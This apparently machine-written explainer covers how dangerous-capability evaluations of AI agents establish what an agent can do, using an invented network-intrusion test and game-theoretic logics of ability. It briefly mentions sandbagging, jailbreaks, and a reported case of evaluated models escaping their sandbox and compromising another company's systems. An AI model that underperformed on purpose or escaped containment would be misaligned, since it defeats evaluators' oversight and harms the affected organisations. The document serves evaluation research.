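# How dangerous-capability evaluations establish what an AI agent can achieve

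## What a dangerous-capability evaluation is

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test, or more often a set of tests, of whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system could cause serious harm if it, or a person using it, tried to. These harms include breaking into computer networks, helping someone build a biological weapon, and escaping the control of the system's operators. Because evaluators can neither wait for such harm nor cause it themselves, they give the system a safe task that resembles the harmful one, record what it does over a number of attempts, and conclude whether it has a particular capability. The hard part is using the recorded attempts to establish what the system could do.

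Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) made an early proposal for these evaluations in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They wanted developers to test whether a model could cause harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Their list of nine dangerous capabilities includes offensive hacking, weapons acquisition, long-range planning and the ability to tell a test from real use. They also distinguished what a model can do from what it is inclined to do.

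### Models, scaffolds, agents and runs

A model is a computer program that has learned from data how to turn inputs into outputs. A language model takes in text and produces text, but it cannot open a file or log in to a machine by itself. It needs a scaffold, which is software that passes the task to the model, carries out the commands the model writes, feeds back the results and keeps notes. An agent is the model and its scaffold together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) describes an agent as a system that adapts to complex tasks, uses tools and acts on its environment with little or no human oversight.

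Not everyone uses the word "agent" this way. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find no standard definition in the research literature, and Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, recommend treating agency as a matter of degree and asking what functions a system can perform. For capability testing, the scaffold matters much more than the label. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) warns that a model that is safe while it can only write text may become unsafe once it has tools. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) adds that a model inside a scaffold receives far larger and more complex inputs than a model answering questions, so a model's answers to questions are a poor guide to what it will do as an agent.

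A claim that a model can do something is therefore incomplete on its own. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, say that an evaluator should state which system the claim is about (name, version, and whether it has had extra training) and the operating conditions (settings, tools, and the budget of text or queries). Doubling the budget or adding a tool changes what the claim is about.

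A run is one attempt at a task, from a fixed starting point until the agent succeeds, gives up or uses up its budget. Models produce their outputs partly by chance, so two runs from the same starting point can go differently. Tabassi and colleagues note that a single score hides this variation. Evaluators therefore repeat the task and count successes. The agent's demonstrated ability is what it achieved in those runs.

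### Capability and propensity

A capability is what a system can do, and how well, under specific conditions. A dangerous capability is one that would let an agent, or a person using it, cause serious harm. A propensity is what the agent tends to do without being asked. For example, a locksmith has the capability to open her neighbour's front door but may have no propensity to do so.

Dangerous capabilities and a propensity to misbehave can each occur without the other. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno observes that an obedient model can be dangerous in the hands of a malicious user, while a disobedient one may be too weak to do much damage. Some harms require both. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in AI models, treats loss of human control as one such harm, since a system would need strong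 capabilities and the propensity to turn them against its overseers.

One reason to test capability on its own is caution. Shevlane and colleagues propose treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that its own aims go wrong. Another reason is that propensity depends on circumstances that may be unknown in advance. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that the less a company knows about the conditions its agent will face, the more its evaluation has to rely on capability.

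In a capability test, evaluators try to remove the effect of propensity by explicitly telling the agent to pursue the goal. A propensity test instead removes skill as an obstacle. *PropensityBench* (2025), for example, gives models simulated dangerous tools and observes whether they use them. Neither kind of test fully separates capability from propensity. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that systems with similar capabilities perform differently on tasks because of dispositions such as risk aversion. An agent that avoids unfamiliar commands can fail a hacking task it has the skill to complete, and its score will not distinguish this from a lack of skill.

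### The agent alone, and a person using it

Some tests have the agent work alone from start to finish, while others measure what a person can do with its help. The second kind is usually an uplift study, which measures the AI system's contribution by comparing the results of people who attempt a task with it to those of a group who attempt the same task with, for instance, only an internet connection.

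Some tests measure what an agent can do alone, while others measure what a person can do with its help, and the results may differ. An agent that always gets stuck at one step may still be dangerous to release, because a user can supply that step. An agent may also add nothing for an expert who already knows everything it knows. The CSIS primer emphasises that a model's risk depends on whether the user is a novice, a trained specialist, or a state programme that already has laboratories and staff. Results also depend on how much of the harmful task the test covers. The primer cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a separate laboratory trial with 153 participants, in which mid-2025 models made no significant difference to completing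 multi-stage work at the bench.

### Four steps, and one network

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research, breaks a capability evaluation into four steps: specify a risk metric, construct a proxy task, elicit capabilities, and extrapolate. The result is an upper limit on what the model should score on the risk metric in a given deployment (the setting where people use the model).

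Suppose a developer is about to release an agent and wants to know whether it could take control of a company's computer network. The figures that follow are invented.

The developer begins by choosing a risk metric, the quantity that represents the harm. This may be a yes-or-no outcome or a count. Redwood Research gives the example of the number of backdoors (hidden ways in) that a model inserts into a company's code each month. For the network, the developer chooses to measure whether the agent, starting from one ordinary employee's account, gains administrator rights over the whole network within 48 hours, without human help, before the company's security staff lock it out. These conditions define what it means to say that the agent "can" take over the network. If the developer removes the security staff or allows a month, the same agent may go from being unable to do it to being able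 to.

Since the developer may not let the agent attack a real company, it needs a proxy task, a safe and testable task that stands in for the harmful one. Its engineers build a simulated network of twenty machines with fictitious employees, plausible files and several security weaknesses like those in real companies. The agent succeeds if it reads a file on the central server that is restricted to administrators. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has run tests of this kind, in which language models attempted simulated multi-step attacks on two custom-built "cyber ranges", which are practice networks for attackers and defenders.

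The result shows only what the agent can do on these twenty machines. The substitute may be too easy, because the engineers planted a way in and perhaps nobody is defending the network. It may also be too hard, because it has no careless employee who would hand over a password. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) warns that proxy tasks may be too narrow and that a less constrained setting may allow approaches the evaluators never tested. However, greater realism carries risks. CSIS recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face.

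The next step is elicitation, in which evaluators use prompting, tooling, extra computation or training to get the agent's best performance. In the first ten runs, with a plain instruction, the agent never reaches the file. The team sees in the logs that the agent finds useful passwords and then loses track of them. They give it a notebook tool and a better prompt, and it reaches the file in three of the next ten runs. Concluding from the first ten runs that the model could not reach the file would have been wrong, even though the agent as first set up could not.

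The model "can" get the file if some way of instructing and equipping it, and some course of action open to it, leads to the file. Three genuine successes are enough to establish this for the simulated network, but no number of failures refutes it, because the team may have missed the setup that works. Redwood Research also distinguishes two things that elicitation has to stand in for. One is the human user who will tinker with the model after release, represented by a "red team" of hired attackers. The other is the model itself, which might do better in deployment because something in the real inputs brings out behaviour that the test did not.

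The last step is to extrapolate from three successes in ten runs on twenty simulated machines to an upper limit for real companies. Suppose the developer concludes that at most half of all attempts on mid-sized firms would succeed. The runs show only that the agent can do at least this well, so the "at most" needs other support. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* concludes that protective measures therefore have to go beyond what the agent demonstrated, and finds no way to be certain how far.

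To turn the floor into a ceiling the developer has to add premises:

- The simulated network is no harder than the real ones in the respects that matter.
- No customer will equip the agent much better than the red team did.
- The agent made a real attempt in the test.
- The deployment will stay as it was when the team tested it.

A hundred more runs on the same machines would make the estimate for those machines more precise, but the four premises would still need other support. For the second premise, Redwood Research suggests comparing the red team's labour and skill with those of the people it represents. A red team of 100 full-time contractors probably outmatches lone terrorists, but not the whole open-source community. For the fourth, the essay recommends repeating the evaluation as tools and training methods improve.

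Test scores can overstate or understate what an agent can do in real use. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" in which systems often do well under controlled conditions and worse in real ones, which would make the scores too alarming. If evaluators leave effective approaches untested, the scores may instead be too reassuring. Both errors can occur with the same system, since an average user may get less out of it than the evaluators did and a determined attacker may get more. Thin evidence does not establish an inability claim, which is the conclusion that an agent cannot reach a harmful goal under stated conditions. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review that found only weak support for loss-of-control scenarios, attributes this weakness to immature evaluation science and explicitly declines to conclude that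 the risk is low.

### Who runs the tests, and what depends on them

Developers test their own models and have the deepest access to them. In Britain, AISI also tests leading models; the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025) reports two years of such testing in areas including cyber security, biology and chemistry, and autonomous behaviour. Testing before release was still voluntary there in August 2026, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026), although the minister responsible declined to rule out legislation. METR, an American non-profit, began a pilot exercise in February 2026 in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). For risks from an agent's own aims,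 METR favours repeating such company-wide assessments over testing a single model just before its release, according to its *June 2026 progress report* (2026).

The results matter because developers tie safeguards to them. METR compared twelve published safety policies from AI developers and lists capability thresholds among their shared components. If a model reaches a threshold, the developer commits to specific protections. A developer may also add safeguards without clear evidence that a model has a dangerous capability. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices to develop biological weapons.

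### What the seven failures leave open

In the invented example, the agent with the notebook failed in seven runs out of ten. It may have missed a plan that would have taken it to the central server every time. The developer is worried about the best strategy available to the agent, but success rates only measure how often the plans it happened to follow worked.

Another unknown is what the agent knew or believed. It may not have known that two servers shared a password, which a real intruder with a contact inside the company might well know. It may also have formed a belief, correct or not, about whether the network was real.

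The agent may also have been unwilling to succeed. Its training may have left it averse to anything that looks like a crime, or it may have been underperforming deliberately, which evaluators call sandbagging. More attempts at the same task would help if the agent had trouble finding a plan. They would help much less if it lacked a crucial fact, and might not help at all if it had decided not to succeed.

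## Ability against opponents and under missing information

Whether an agent can take over a company's network depends on what the company's security staff do and what the agent knows each time it chooses a command. Logicians have used simple games to study both dependencies since the late 1990s, and their definitions of "can" are exact enough to show where two claims about the same player differ. They write about robbers, robots and web servers rather than capability evaluations, so applying their definitions to the developer's simulated network extends their work.

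### A plan that works whatever the others do

In Coalition Logic, which Marc Pauly developed in the early 2000s, a group of players can bring about an outcome if it has a joint action that leads to the outcome no matter what everyone else does. A game has a set of states. In each state all players choose their actions at the same time, and the combination of choices determines the next state. Let C be the group, φ the outcome, and o(s, a, b) the state that follows s when the group plays a and everyone else plays b. Wang (2026), in *A Logic of Inability*, gives a definition that amounts to this:

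> C can ensure φ in state s if and only if there is an action a such that, for every action b, φ is true in o(s, a, b).

Because "there is" comes before "for every", the group must choose one action before it knows what the others will do, and that action must work against all of their possible choices.

Coalition Logic covers only a single move, but breaking into a network takes many. Alternating-time Temporal Logic (ATL), by Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman, covers whole plays, which are sequences of states. A strategy in ATL specifies an action for every situation the player might reach. Many plays remain possible after a player fixes a strategy, because the others can still act in different ways. The player can achieve a goal if at least one strategy makes the goal true on every play that remains possible. A goal may concern the next state, some later state or all later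 states, or it may require one condition to hold until another does. The developer wants to know whether its agent can achieve a goal of this last kind, which is to keep its access until it has administrator rights.

Bulling and Jamroga, in *Comparing Variants of Strategic Ability*, illustrate the definition with two equally strong robots that push a carriage from opposite sides around a loop of three positions, numbered 0, 1 and 2. If both push or both wait, the carriage stays where it is. If only one pushes, the carriage moves one position in that robot's direction. Starting from position 0, robot 1 cannot guarantee that the carriage ever reaches position 1, because robot 2 might make the same choice as robot 1 every time. Together the robots can guarantee it, for instance if robot 1 always pushes and robot 2 always waits. Robot 1 can also prevent the carriage from ever reaching position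 1, by waiting in position 0 and pushing in position 2.

### Inability, and who is in control

Negating the definition of ability turns both quantifiers around:

> C is unable to ensure φ in state s if and only if, for every action a, there is an action b such that φ is false in o(s, a, b).

Even when every plan a group could choose has a countermove, its opponents may not be able to force it to fail, because different plans may need different countermoves. Wang proves this with the game of matching pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails and player 1 wants the choices to match. Player 1 cannot ensure a match, since player 2 could pick the opposite side. Player 2 cannot ensure a mismatch either, since player 1 could pick the same side.

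The same can happen on a network. Suppose that the agent can reach the central server through either of two other machines, that the security staff can watch only one of them each night, and that neither side knows the other's choice. Neither side can guarantee the outcome it wants. If the agent picks a machine at random, it gets in about half the time. Under the definition above, the agent is still "unable" to enter, and using that word in a safety report without explanation would be dangerous. Wang, who proposes using inability to state safety requirements for AI systems, also cautions that a system's inability to guarantee harm does not completely guarantee safety, because some combinations of actions may still lead to harm.

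If a group cannot ensure an outcome, no smaller group within it can. The converse does not hold. In Wang's counterexample, the outcome occurs only if two players both choose a particular action, so the pair can ensure it but neither player can alone. Finding that an agent alone cannot ensure an outcome therefore does not show that the agent and a user together cannot. A finding that the two together cannot ensure it would also apply to the agent alone.

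An agent that cannot guarantee a modest goal cannot guarantee a more demanding goal that includes it. If it cannot guarantee access to one more account, it cannot guarantee taking over the network by a route that requires another account. However, an agent may be unable to guarantee either of two outcomes individually and still be able to guarantee that at least one of them happens. Suppose the staff can protect the payroll server or the mail server but not both, and the agent can see which one is open. The agent cannot guarantee access to a particular server, but it can always get into one of them. A developer that tests for each server separately would record two inabilities and miss this ability.

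### The robber and the safe

ATL's original definition assumes that players always know which state they are in. Jamroga and Ågotnes, in *Constructive Knowledge*, use a bank robbery to show what goes wrong when they don't. A banker sets the code of a safe to 0 or 1 and leaves. A robber who doesn't know the code then types a digit. The safe opens if the digit is right, but otherwise the vault door closes and traps him inside.

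For each code there is a plan that works. In ATL the two plans combine into one strategy, which is to wait for the banker to set the code and then type 0 if it is 0 and 1 if it is 1. By ATL's definition the robber can therefore open the safe, and this is true even before the banker chooses a code. A later logic called ATEL added operators for knowledge to ATL without changing the notion of a strategy. In ATEL the robber also knows that he can open the safe. This is absurd, because the vault looks the same to him under both codes and he cannot follow an instruction that depends on the difference.

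The repair is to count only strategies that the player could carry out. Write q ~ q′ if the player cannot tell state q from state q′. A strategy f is uniform if it prescribes the same action in states that look alike:

> If q ~ q′, then f(q) = f(q′).

Inside the vault, this means the robber must type the same digit whichever code the banker chose. Typing either 0 or 1 fails if the banker chose the other digit, so from the start of the game he has no uniform strategy that guarantees success. With a five-digit code he would have 100,000 options, each of which would work for exactly one code.

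A successful uniform strategy can exist without the agent knowing which strategy it is. Suppose the banker has set the code to 0 and left. The uniform strategy "type 0, whatever the code is" now opens the safe. The robber can work out that a successful strategy exists, because one of the two digits must be right, but he doesn't know which. Jamroga and Ågotnes point out that asking only whether a uniform strategy exists has a strange consequence. The robber lacks the ability to open the safe before the banker sets the code but has it a moment later, although he has only waited and has learned nothing.

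What he lacks is again a matter of the order of quantifiers:

- He knows that some strategy works if, in every state he considers possible, there is a strategy that succeeds.
- He knows which strategy works if there is one strategy that succeeds in every state he considers possible.

With these distinctions Jamroga and Ågotnes separate four levels of ability, from strongest to weakest:

1. The player has an executable winning strategy and knows which one it is.
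2. The player knows that an executable winning strategy exists.
3. An executable winning strategy exists, whether or not the player knows it.
4. The player might happen to behave in a way that wins, though perhaps no executable strategy describes that behaviour.

Each level implies the ones below it. The robber is at level 4 before the banker acts and at level 2 afterwards, and he reaches level 1 only if somebody tells him the code. An agent on the simulated network might be in the same position. If two servers share a password, the agent could execute the instruction "try the first server's password on the second", so it is at least at level 3. An engineer who knows how the network is built can see this, but that knowledge does not establish that the agent would pick this instruction out of all the others.

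A player can act on knowledge that only other players have. In another example from *Constructive Knowledge*, a company cannot tell which of three phases the economy is in, so it does not know which production decision will succeed. One adviser can recognise only the first phase, and another only the last. During the middle phase, neither adviser can identify the right decision alone, but they can if they pool what they know, and the company can then carry it out. Similarly, a user can tell an agent which password to try, or an agent can tell a user which command to type.

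An agent can know which strategy works without knowing the state at the start. Fervari, Herzig and colleagues (2017), in *Strategically Knowing How*, describe a doctor who wants to cure a patient's pain but does not know whether the patient has an allergy. Without the allergy, pills cure the pain and surgery is not an option. With it, pills may or may not work, but surgery always does. If the doctor has no way to find out, she knows that some treatment will work but not which one. If she can test for the allergy, she can follow a single plan that works in both cases, which is to test first and then give pills or operate depending on the result. Fervari and colleagues count her as knowing how to cure the pain even before she tests, because she already knows that this plan will succeed.

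### Objective, a priori and empirical ability

The doctor's plan relies on information that she does not have yet. Goranko and Hawke, in *On the Dynamics of Information and Abilities of Players in Multi-Player Games*, deal with such cases by separating what a player knows or believes about the game before it starts from the information that the player builds up during play. A priori information concerns the rules and structure of the game, and it may contain mistakes as well as gaps. Empirical information comes from observing, remembering and reasoning about the course of play. They distinguish three kinds of ability accordingly:

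- Objective ability is what a player could guarantee with perfect information about the game and the play.
- A priori ability is what a player can guarantee using only the information about the game it has before play begins.
- Empirical ability is what a player can guarantee given the information it gains, or loses, during play.

The field's vocabulary is not settled. Bulling and Jamroga use "objective ability" for level 3 in the list above, where an executable strategy exists but the player may not know it. This section follows Goranko and Hawke, who use the term for ability that ignores any limits on the player's information.

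In the first of Goranko and Hawke's games, a player can resolve his uncertainty during play. After player 1 moves, player 2 may later find himself in either of two positions that he cannot tell apart from the rules alone. One move wins in the first position and loses in the second, and another does the opposite, so player 2 has no a priori ability to win. During play, however, he may remember how he reached his position and so know which one it is. If his memory is poor, he can try a third move that has different results in the two positions and learn from what happens. An AI agent does much the same when it runs a command to find out which machine it is on.

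Their second game is about a false belief. In each of many rounds, player 1 chooses between two moves. Player 2 wrongly believes that both moves lead to the same position, so he chooses the wrong reply to one of them. After a few rounds he may realise what player 1's move does, and from then on he can win, but only if he remembers his mistakes and can change his strategy. An agent tested in ten separate runs, each starting from the same point with an empty memory, cannot remember its mistakes from earlier runs. If it wrongly believes that a server is unreachable, it can act on that belief in all ten.

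A player's information can also get worse during a game. In the third game, player 2 knows the rules perfectly and the right reply to each of player 1's moves, so he has the a priori ability to win. But then he fails to see which move player 1 makes. Goranko and Hawke give the example of a robot with a faulty sensor. Because the two resulting positions look the same to him, he has to make the same reply in both and can no longer guarantee a win. The agent in the invented network test, which found passwords and then lost track of them, had a problem of this kind.

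What a player can guarantee may depend on how much it can remember. Bulling and Jamroga return to the carriage, but now robot 1 cannot tell position 0 from position 2, and robot 2 cannot tell position 0 from position 1. The robots want to bring the carriage to position 1 and keep it there. They have no strategy for this if each can react only to what it currently perceives. If they remember what they have perceived, then for the first three steps one can push while the other waits, after which both know where the carriage is. They can then take it to position 1 and stop. The agent's notebook tool similarly lets the agent act on what it saw earlier.

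In Goranko and Hawke's fourth game, player 2 learns something by reasoning about his opponent. He cannot see which of two positions player 1 has moved to, but he knows what she wants, and only one of the positions guarantees it. He concludes that she chose that position and replies correctly. Goranko and Hawke class this conclusion as empirical information because it concerns which plays will occur, not what the rules are, even though he could reach it before the game starts. His ability is fragile because he gives the wrong reply if player 1 makes a mistake or wants something else. An intruder that relies on security staff to behave sensibly takes the same kind of risk.

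### The formal definitions and their limits

Goranko and Hawke formalise these ideas by giving each player two information relations. The a priori relation links a state q to a state q′ if the player considers q′ a possible alternative to q in the structure of the game. The empirical relation links histories, which are sequences of states up to the present. It links a history h to a history h′ if, when h has happened, the player considers it possible that h′ has happened instead. The two relations agree for a history of only one state, because nothing has happened yet. A link may run in only one direction, since a player who mistakes q for q′ may still recognise q′ when in it.

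With θ for the goal, the three definitions read:

- Player i has the objective ability to achieve θ from state q if some strategy f, which assigns an action to each state, makes θ true on every play from q that is consistent with f.
- Player i has the a priori ability if some such f is also uniform with respect to the a priori relation.
- Player i has the empirical ability if some strategy F, which assigns an action to each history, is uniform with respect to the empirical relation and makes θ true on every play from q that is consistent with F.

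The formal definitions are weaker than the informal descriptions suggest, because they check only plays that begin in the actual state. Once the banker has set the code to 0, the strategy "type 0" is uniform and succeeds on every play from that point, so the robber has the a priori ability to open the safe even though he doesn't know which digit to type. To get the sensible answer, one must apply the definition at the state before the banker's move, or add the requirement from *Constructive Knowledge* that one strategy must succeed in every state the player considers possible.

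Goranko and Hawke acknowledge that uniformity also treats a false belief as mere uncertainty. In their second game, the mistaken player would always choose the losing reply in the position he misjudges. Under the formal definition, he can still use the strategy of giving the other reply in both positions, which wins in the position he misjudges.

Goranko and Hawke call their paper a preliminary report and concede that its semantics is too abstract for practical use. The game's description does not include the empirical relation, so somebody has to compute it from assumptions about how well the player observes, remembers and reasons. Their scale starts with a device that performs a fixed sequence of actions whatever happens, followed by a player that can observe, one that can also remember, and one that can also reason about what it has observed and remembered. For an AI agent, these abilities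 depend on the scaffold as well as the model, and evaluators are often unsure what a tested agent knows or believes at a given moment.

Even with a complete description, no algorithm can correctly decide in every case whether a winning strategy exists for players who remember the whole history but see only part of the state. This general problem is undecidable. Limiting how much the players remember makes it decidable, but also somewhat less realistic. Evaluators can therefore take precise questions from this literature, but they cannot use it to calculate whether a particular agent could break into a particular company.

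### Which ability implies which

Some relations between the three abilities hold in every game, and others need a condition.

| Inference | Does it hold? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| From a priori to objective ability | Always | Perfect information does not take away a strategy that already works |
| From empirical to objective ability | Always | The same reason applies |
| From objective ability to either of the others | Not in general | The robber could open the safe if he knew the code |
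| From a priori to empirical ability | If play never takes information away | A player may fail to see the opponent's move |
| From empirical to a priori ability | If play never adds information | A player may learn which position he is in |

Neither a priori nor empirical ability limits the other, except for goals only one move away, where the two coincide. An agent whose instructions leave out the layout of the network may be able to find it by scanning, so a reviewer who concludes from the instructions that the agent lacks the information it needs has judged only its a priori ability. An agent given a complete map may lose track of where it is on the map during a long attempt, so a developer can't conclude from the map alone that the agent can carry out the whole attack.

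Only objective ability sets an upper bound on what an agent can achieve. If no strategy would succeed even with perfect information, then a leaked password or clever guess can't make the agent succeed in the same game, so the inability claim holds even if the evaluator is wrong about what the agent knew. This kind of claim is also the hardest to support, because the evaluator has to rule out every strategy available on the network, including those nobody has thought of.

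Empirical ability, despite its name, is a claim about which strategies are open to a player and what would happen under each of them, not a record of observed success. A player may have it without ever having played, just as the doctor knows how to cure the patient before she has treated anyone. A player can also succeed without it, as when a robber opens the safe by guessing the right digit but had no reliable way to do so. This difference is one reason to ask whether evaluators should report strategic capacity and demonstrated ability separately.

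### Guarantees and success rates

The definitions above all require a guarantee: a strategy counts only if it reaches the goal on every play consistent with it. An evaluator usually has a success rate instead, such as three runs out of ten. An agent can have a high success rate when no strategy guarantees the goal, or a low one even though such a strategy exists.

A player without a guaranteed way to win may still succeed often. A robber who guesses the code at random opens the two-code safe half the time and a five-digit safe once in 100,000 attempts. Under ATL with uniform strategies, he lacks the ability to open either safe, even though the two-code safe is much less secure. A player who has a guaranteed strategy may also fail often if it overlooks that strategy, as the agent with the notebook may have overlooked a plan that always leads to the central server.

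Probabilities make it possible to state the difference precisely. Let P(σ, τ) be the probability that the agent succeeds when it follows strategy σ and the defenders follow strategy τ. Three separate questions then arise:

- Is there a σ such that P(σ, τ) = 1 for every τ? This is close to the logicians' question about guarantees.
- How large is P(σ, τ) for the σ that the agent used and the τ that it met? A success rate estimates this number.
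- How large can P(σ, τ) become, over every σ open to the agent, when τ is what the defenders of a real network would do? A developer who wants an upper limit on the risk needs this number.

The example of the two machines gives three different answers. The answer to the first question is no, because the agent cannot guarantee entry. If the staff in the test always watch the same machine and the agent, not knowing this, chooses at random, it will succeed about 50 per cent of the time. If the staff of a real company have the same habit and the agent can discover it, for example by noticing which machine records more activity, the best available strategy succeeds every time. More runs with the same random choice would make the estimate of 50 per cent more precise but would never show that the agent could reach 100 per cent.

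Defenders can improve their position by choosing at random with equal chances, because the agent then gets in half the time whatever it does. The agent can also choose at random, which gives it a one-in-two chance whatever the defenders do. Each side can therefore guarantee a probability of success, though not success itself. Researchers have extended ATL to games with probabilities, and this extension is more relevant to dangerous capabilities because an attack that works half the time is still a serious threat.

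The claim "the agent is unable to take over the network" can therefore be weak or strong. In Wang's sense, it means only that no strategy succeeds against every response. Before a release, a developer would like to make the much stronger claim that no strategy open to the agent would succeed with more than some small probability against the defenders it will actually meet. Evidence that no strategy succeeds against every response does not support this stronger claim.

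### When the opponent's type is unknown

Defenders and evaluators can lack information too, because they may not know what kind of agent they face. *Capacity ATL* (Ballot, Malvone and colleagues, 2023) extends ATL to games in which each player secretly has one of several "capacities", each allowing a certain set of actions. Its examples include a sports player who does not know at first whether the opponent is left-handed, and cyber attackers with different resources and skills.

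A later version adds imperfect information about states and actions. *Strategic Reasoning with Capacity-Constrained Agents and Imperfect Information*, by Ballot, Malvone and colleagues, models a defender who can switch a web server between two programs, Apache and Nginx. The attacker can get an ordinary user's session only through Nginx. To gain full control from there, one type of attacker needs the server to run Apache and the other needs it to run Nginx. The defender does not know which type it faces, but if it switches to Apache and stays there, an attacker can gain full control only by revealing its type.

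In these games, a type remains possible as long as it allows every action the player has taken so far. Using an exploit therefore rules out every type that lacks it, but no type is ruled out when a player doesn't use one. Ballot and colleagues note that the order and repetition of the same moves don't affect which types remain possible. Applied to a capability test, the rule implies that an agent that never uses an exploit may still be able to use it, however many times it repeats the same unsuccessful commands. To learn more from the fact that the agent didn't use the exploit, an evaluator must assume something about how often an agent that had it would have used it.

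## What a success or a failure in a test shows about capability

The logics of games start from a full description of what each player can do, but an evaluator has to find out what an AI agent can do. One of the oldest philosophical accounts of ability links it to trying. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin adapt this account to language models. They propose that a model can do X exactly when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried", and they call this the conditional analysis of model abilities. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* uses nearly the same definition, with an exception for unfavourable background conditions.

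### What counts as doing it

Harding and Sharadin's running example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. To find out, someone could show him a number of vases, ask him whether each is genuine, and then compare his answers with what experts already know. The choice of vases and the rule for marking his answers together define success, and Harding and Sharadin call this pair an operationalisation construct. In the invented network test, the construct consists of the twenty simulated machines and the rule that the agent succeeds if it reads the restricted file.

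A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is meant to measure. If Kevin is tested only on Yuan vases, his score is evidence about his ability with Ming vases only to the extent that the two kinds are alike. Harding and Sharadin say there is reason to trust a test if it looks like a good match for the ability, agrees with other tests of the same ability, and differs enough from tests of other abilities. The developer could check for agreement by building a second network with different weaknesses and testing the agent on it. If the agent did well on one network and badly on the other, at least one of the tests would be measuring something narrower than the ability to break into networks.

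Ecological validity is the part of construct validity that concerns the setting in which a model will be used. If a model will mostly judge whether reviews of romantic comedies are favourable, a good test contains many reviews of romantic comedies. A test can therefore be valid for one deployment and not for another. For example, a simulated office network might represent an accounting firm well but a hospital full of old medical equipment poorly.

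### Reliability, competence and coincidence

The crudest test would be to hand Kevin one vase under one set of conditions and conclude that he has the ability if he gets it right and lacks it if he doesn't. Harding and Sharadin use this test's faults to work out what a better account of capability needs.

A success in a test may be luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from its vocabulary. UNIFORM could write any answer that a language model has ever written. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, its chance of producing one particular ten-token command is about one in 10⁴⁷. Nobody would say that UNIFORM can hack into a server just because it could type the right commands. A capability therefore requires some reliability over a range of test items.

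Kevin may also know his vases and still get them wrong because the room is dark or he is distracted. Linguists and cognitive scientists call the ability competence and the behaviour that shows it performance. Harding and Sharadin argue that people who test AI models often fail to distinguish the two. A model may answer far better when its prompt includes worked examples or asks for the reasoning before the answer. A "jailbreak", a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training, can produce answers that the model otherwise refuses to give. In their view, these prompts change the model's performance but not its competence.

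The remaining fault is that someone can succeed without having the ability being tested. This is harder to see, because no number of successes rules it out. Kevin might have seen all of these vases before and memorised their labels. Or he might be separating worn vases from well-kept ones, and in this collection the worn ones happen to be the forgeries. Either way, he would score perfectly without being able to detect a forgery. Harding and Sharadin use the term "non-coincidence" for the requirement that an account of capability exclude such cases. Their example from AI is BERT, an early language model that did well on standard tests of whether a conclusion follows from given premises. McCoy and colleagues found that simple rules of thumb explained most of its success, such as accepting any conclusion that shares enough words with the premises. When they wrote examples on which these rules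 give the wrong answer, BERT's performance fell.

A shortcut succeeds by coincidence only if it fails in other cases. Harding and Sharadin accept that if Kevin's rule of thumb worked on every vase, he would be able to detect forgeries. They also accept that if an auctioneer gives him only vases he has memorised, he can detect forgeries in that job, though not in general. Similarly, an agent that knows nothing about networks except a list of factory-set passwords can hardly be said to be able to hack, but it could still do great damage to companies that never changed those passwords. To predict where the trick will stop working, an evaluator needs to know that the agent relies on it, but the agent can be judged dangerous without knowing this.

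### An agent that is handed the answer

Since poor conditions can hide an ability, a natural definition is that a model can do X if it reliably does X under at least one set of background conditions. Harding and Sharadin call this the orthodox view and think that most people in machine learning hold it. The invented developer reasoned in much this way after the agent reached the file with the help of the notebook and the better prompt.

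The orthodox view satisfies the first two requirements because it demands reliability and allows for failures under bad conditions. But suppose the engineers write all the commands needed to reach the file into the agent's instructions, and the agent copies them out and reaches the file in ten runs out of ten. The agent now succeeds reliably under some conditions, so the orthodox view implies that it can break into the network, and that any program that copies text can too.

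Harding and Sharadin's remedy is to count only the successes that come from trying. In slightly simplified form, their definition is:

> A model can do X, as a given test defines X, if and only if there are background conditions under which it reliably succeeds at X on the test items where its output is best explained as being directed at X.

"Trying" is their shorthand for the clause about the best explanation. It doesn't require a will, an intention or any inner experience. An explanation is good, on their account, if it correctly predicts what would happen if things were different, and they turn this into a test of behaviour. An output is directed at X if:

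- it changes when someone alters the input in a way that matters to X;
- it stays the same when someone alters the input in a way that doesn't matter to X.

A model that answers 57 to the question "What is 23 + 34?" may not be adding. If it is adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, and replacing "+" with "plus" should not. If the user has told the model to always output 57, the answer is correct but stays the same when 23 becomes 24, so the model was not trying to add. If the user has asked for a random number between 50 and 60 and the model happens to produce 57, the answer will probably change when "plus" replaces "+", although the sum is the same.

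The engineers can test the copying agent in the same way, by moving the planted weakness to another machine and leaving the list of commands unchanged. An agent that was trying to break in would find that the commands no longer work and look for another way. If the agent only types out the list, its ten successes aren't evidence that it can break in by itself.

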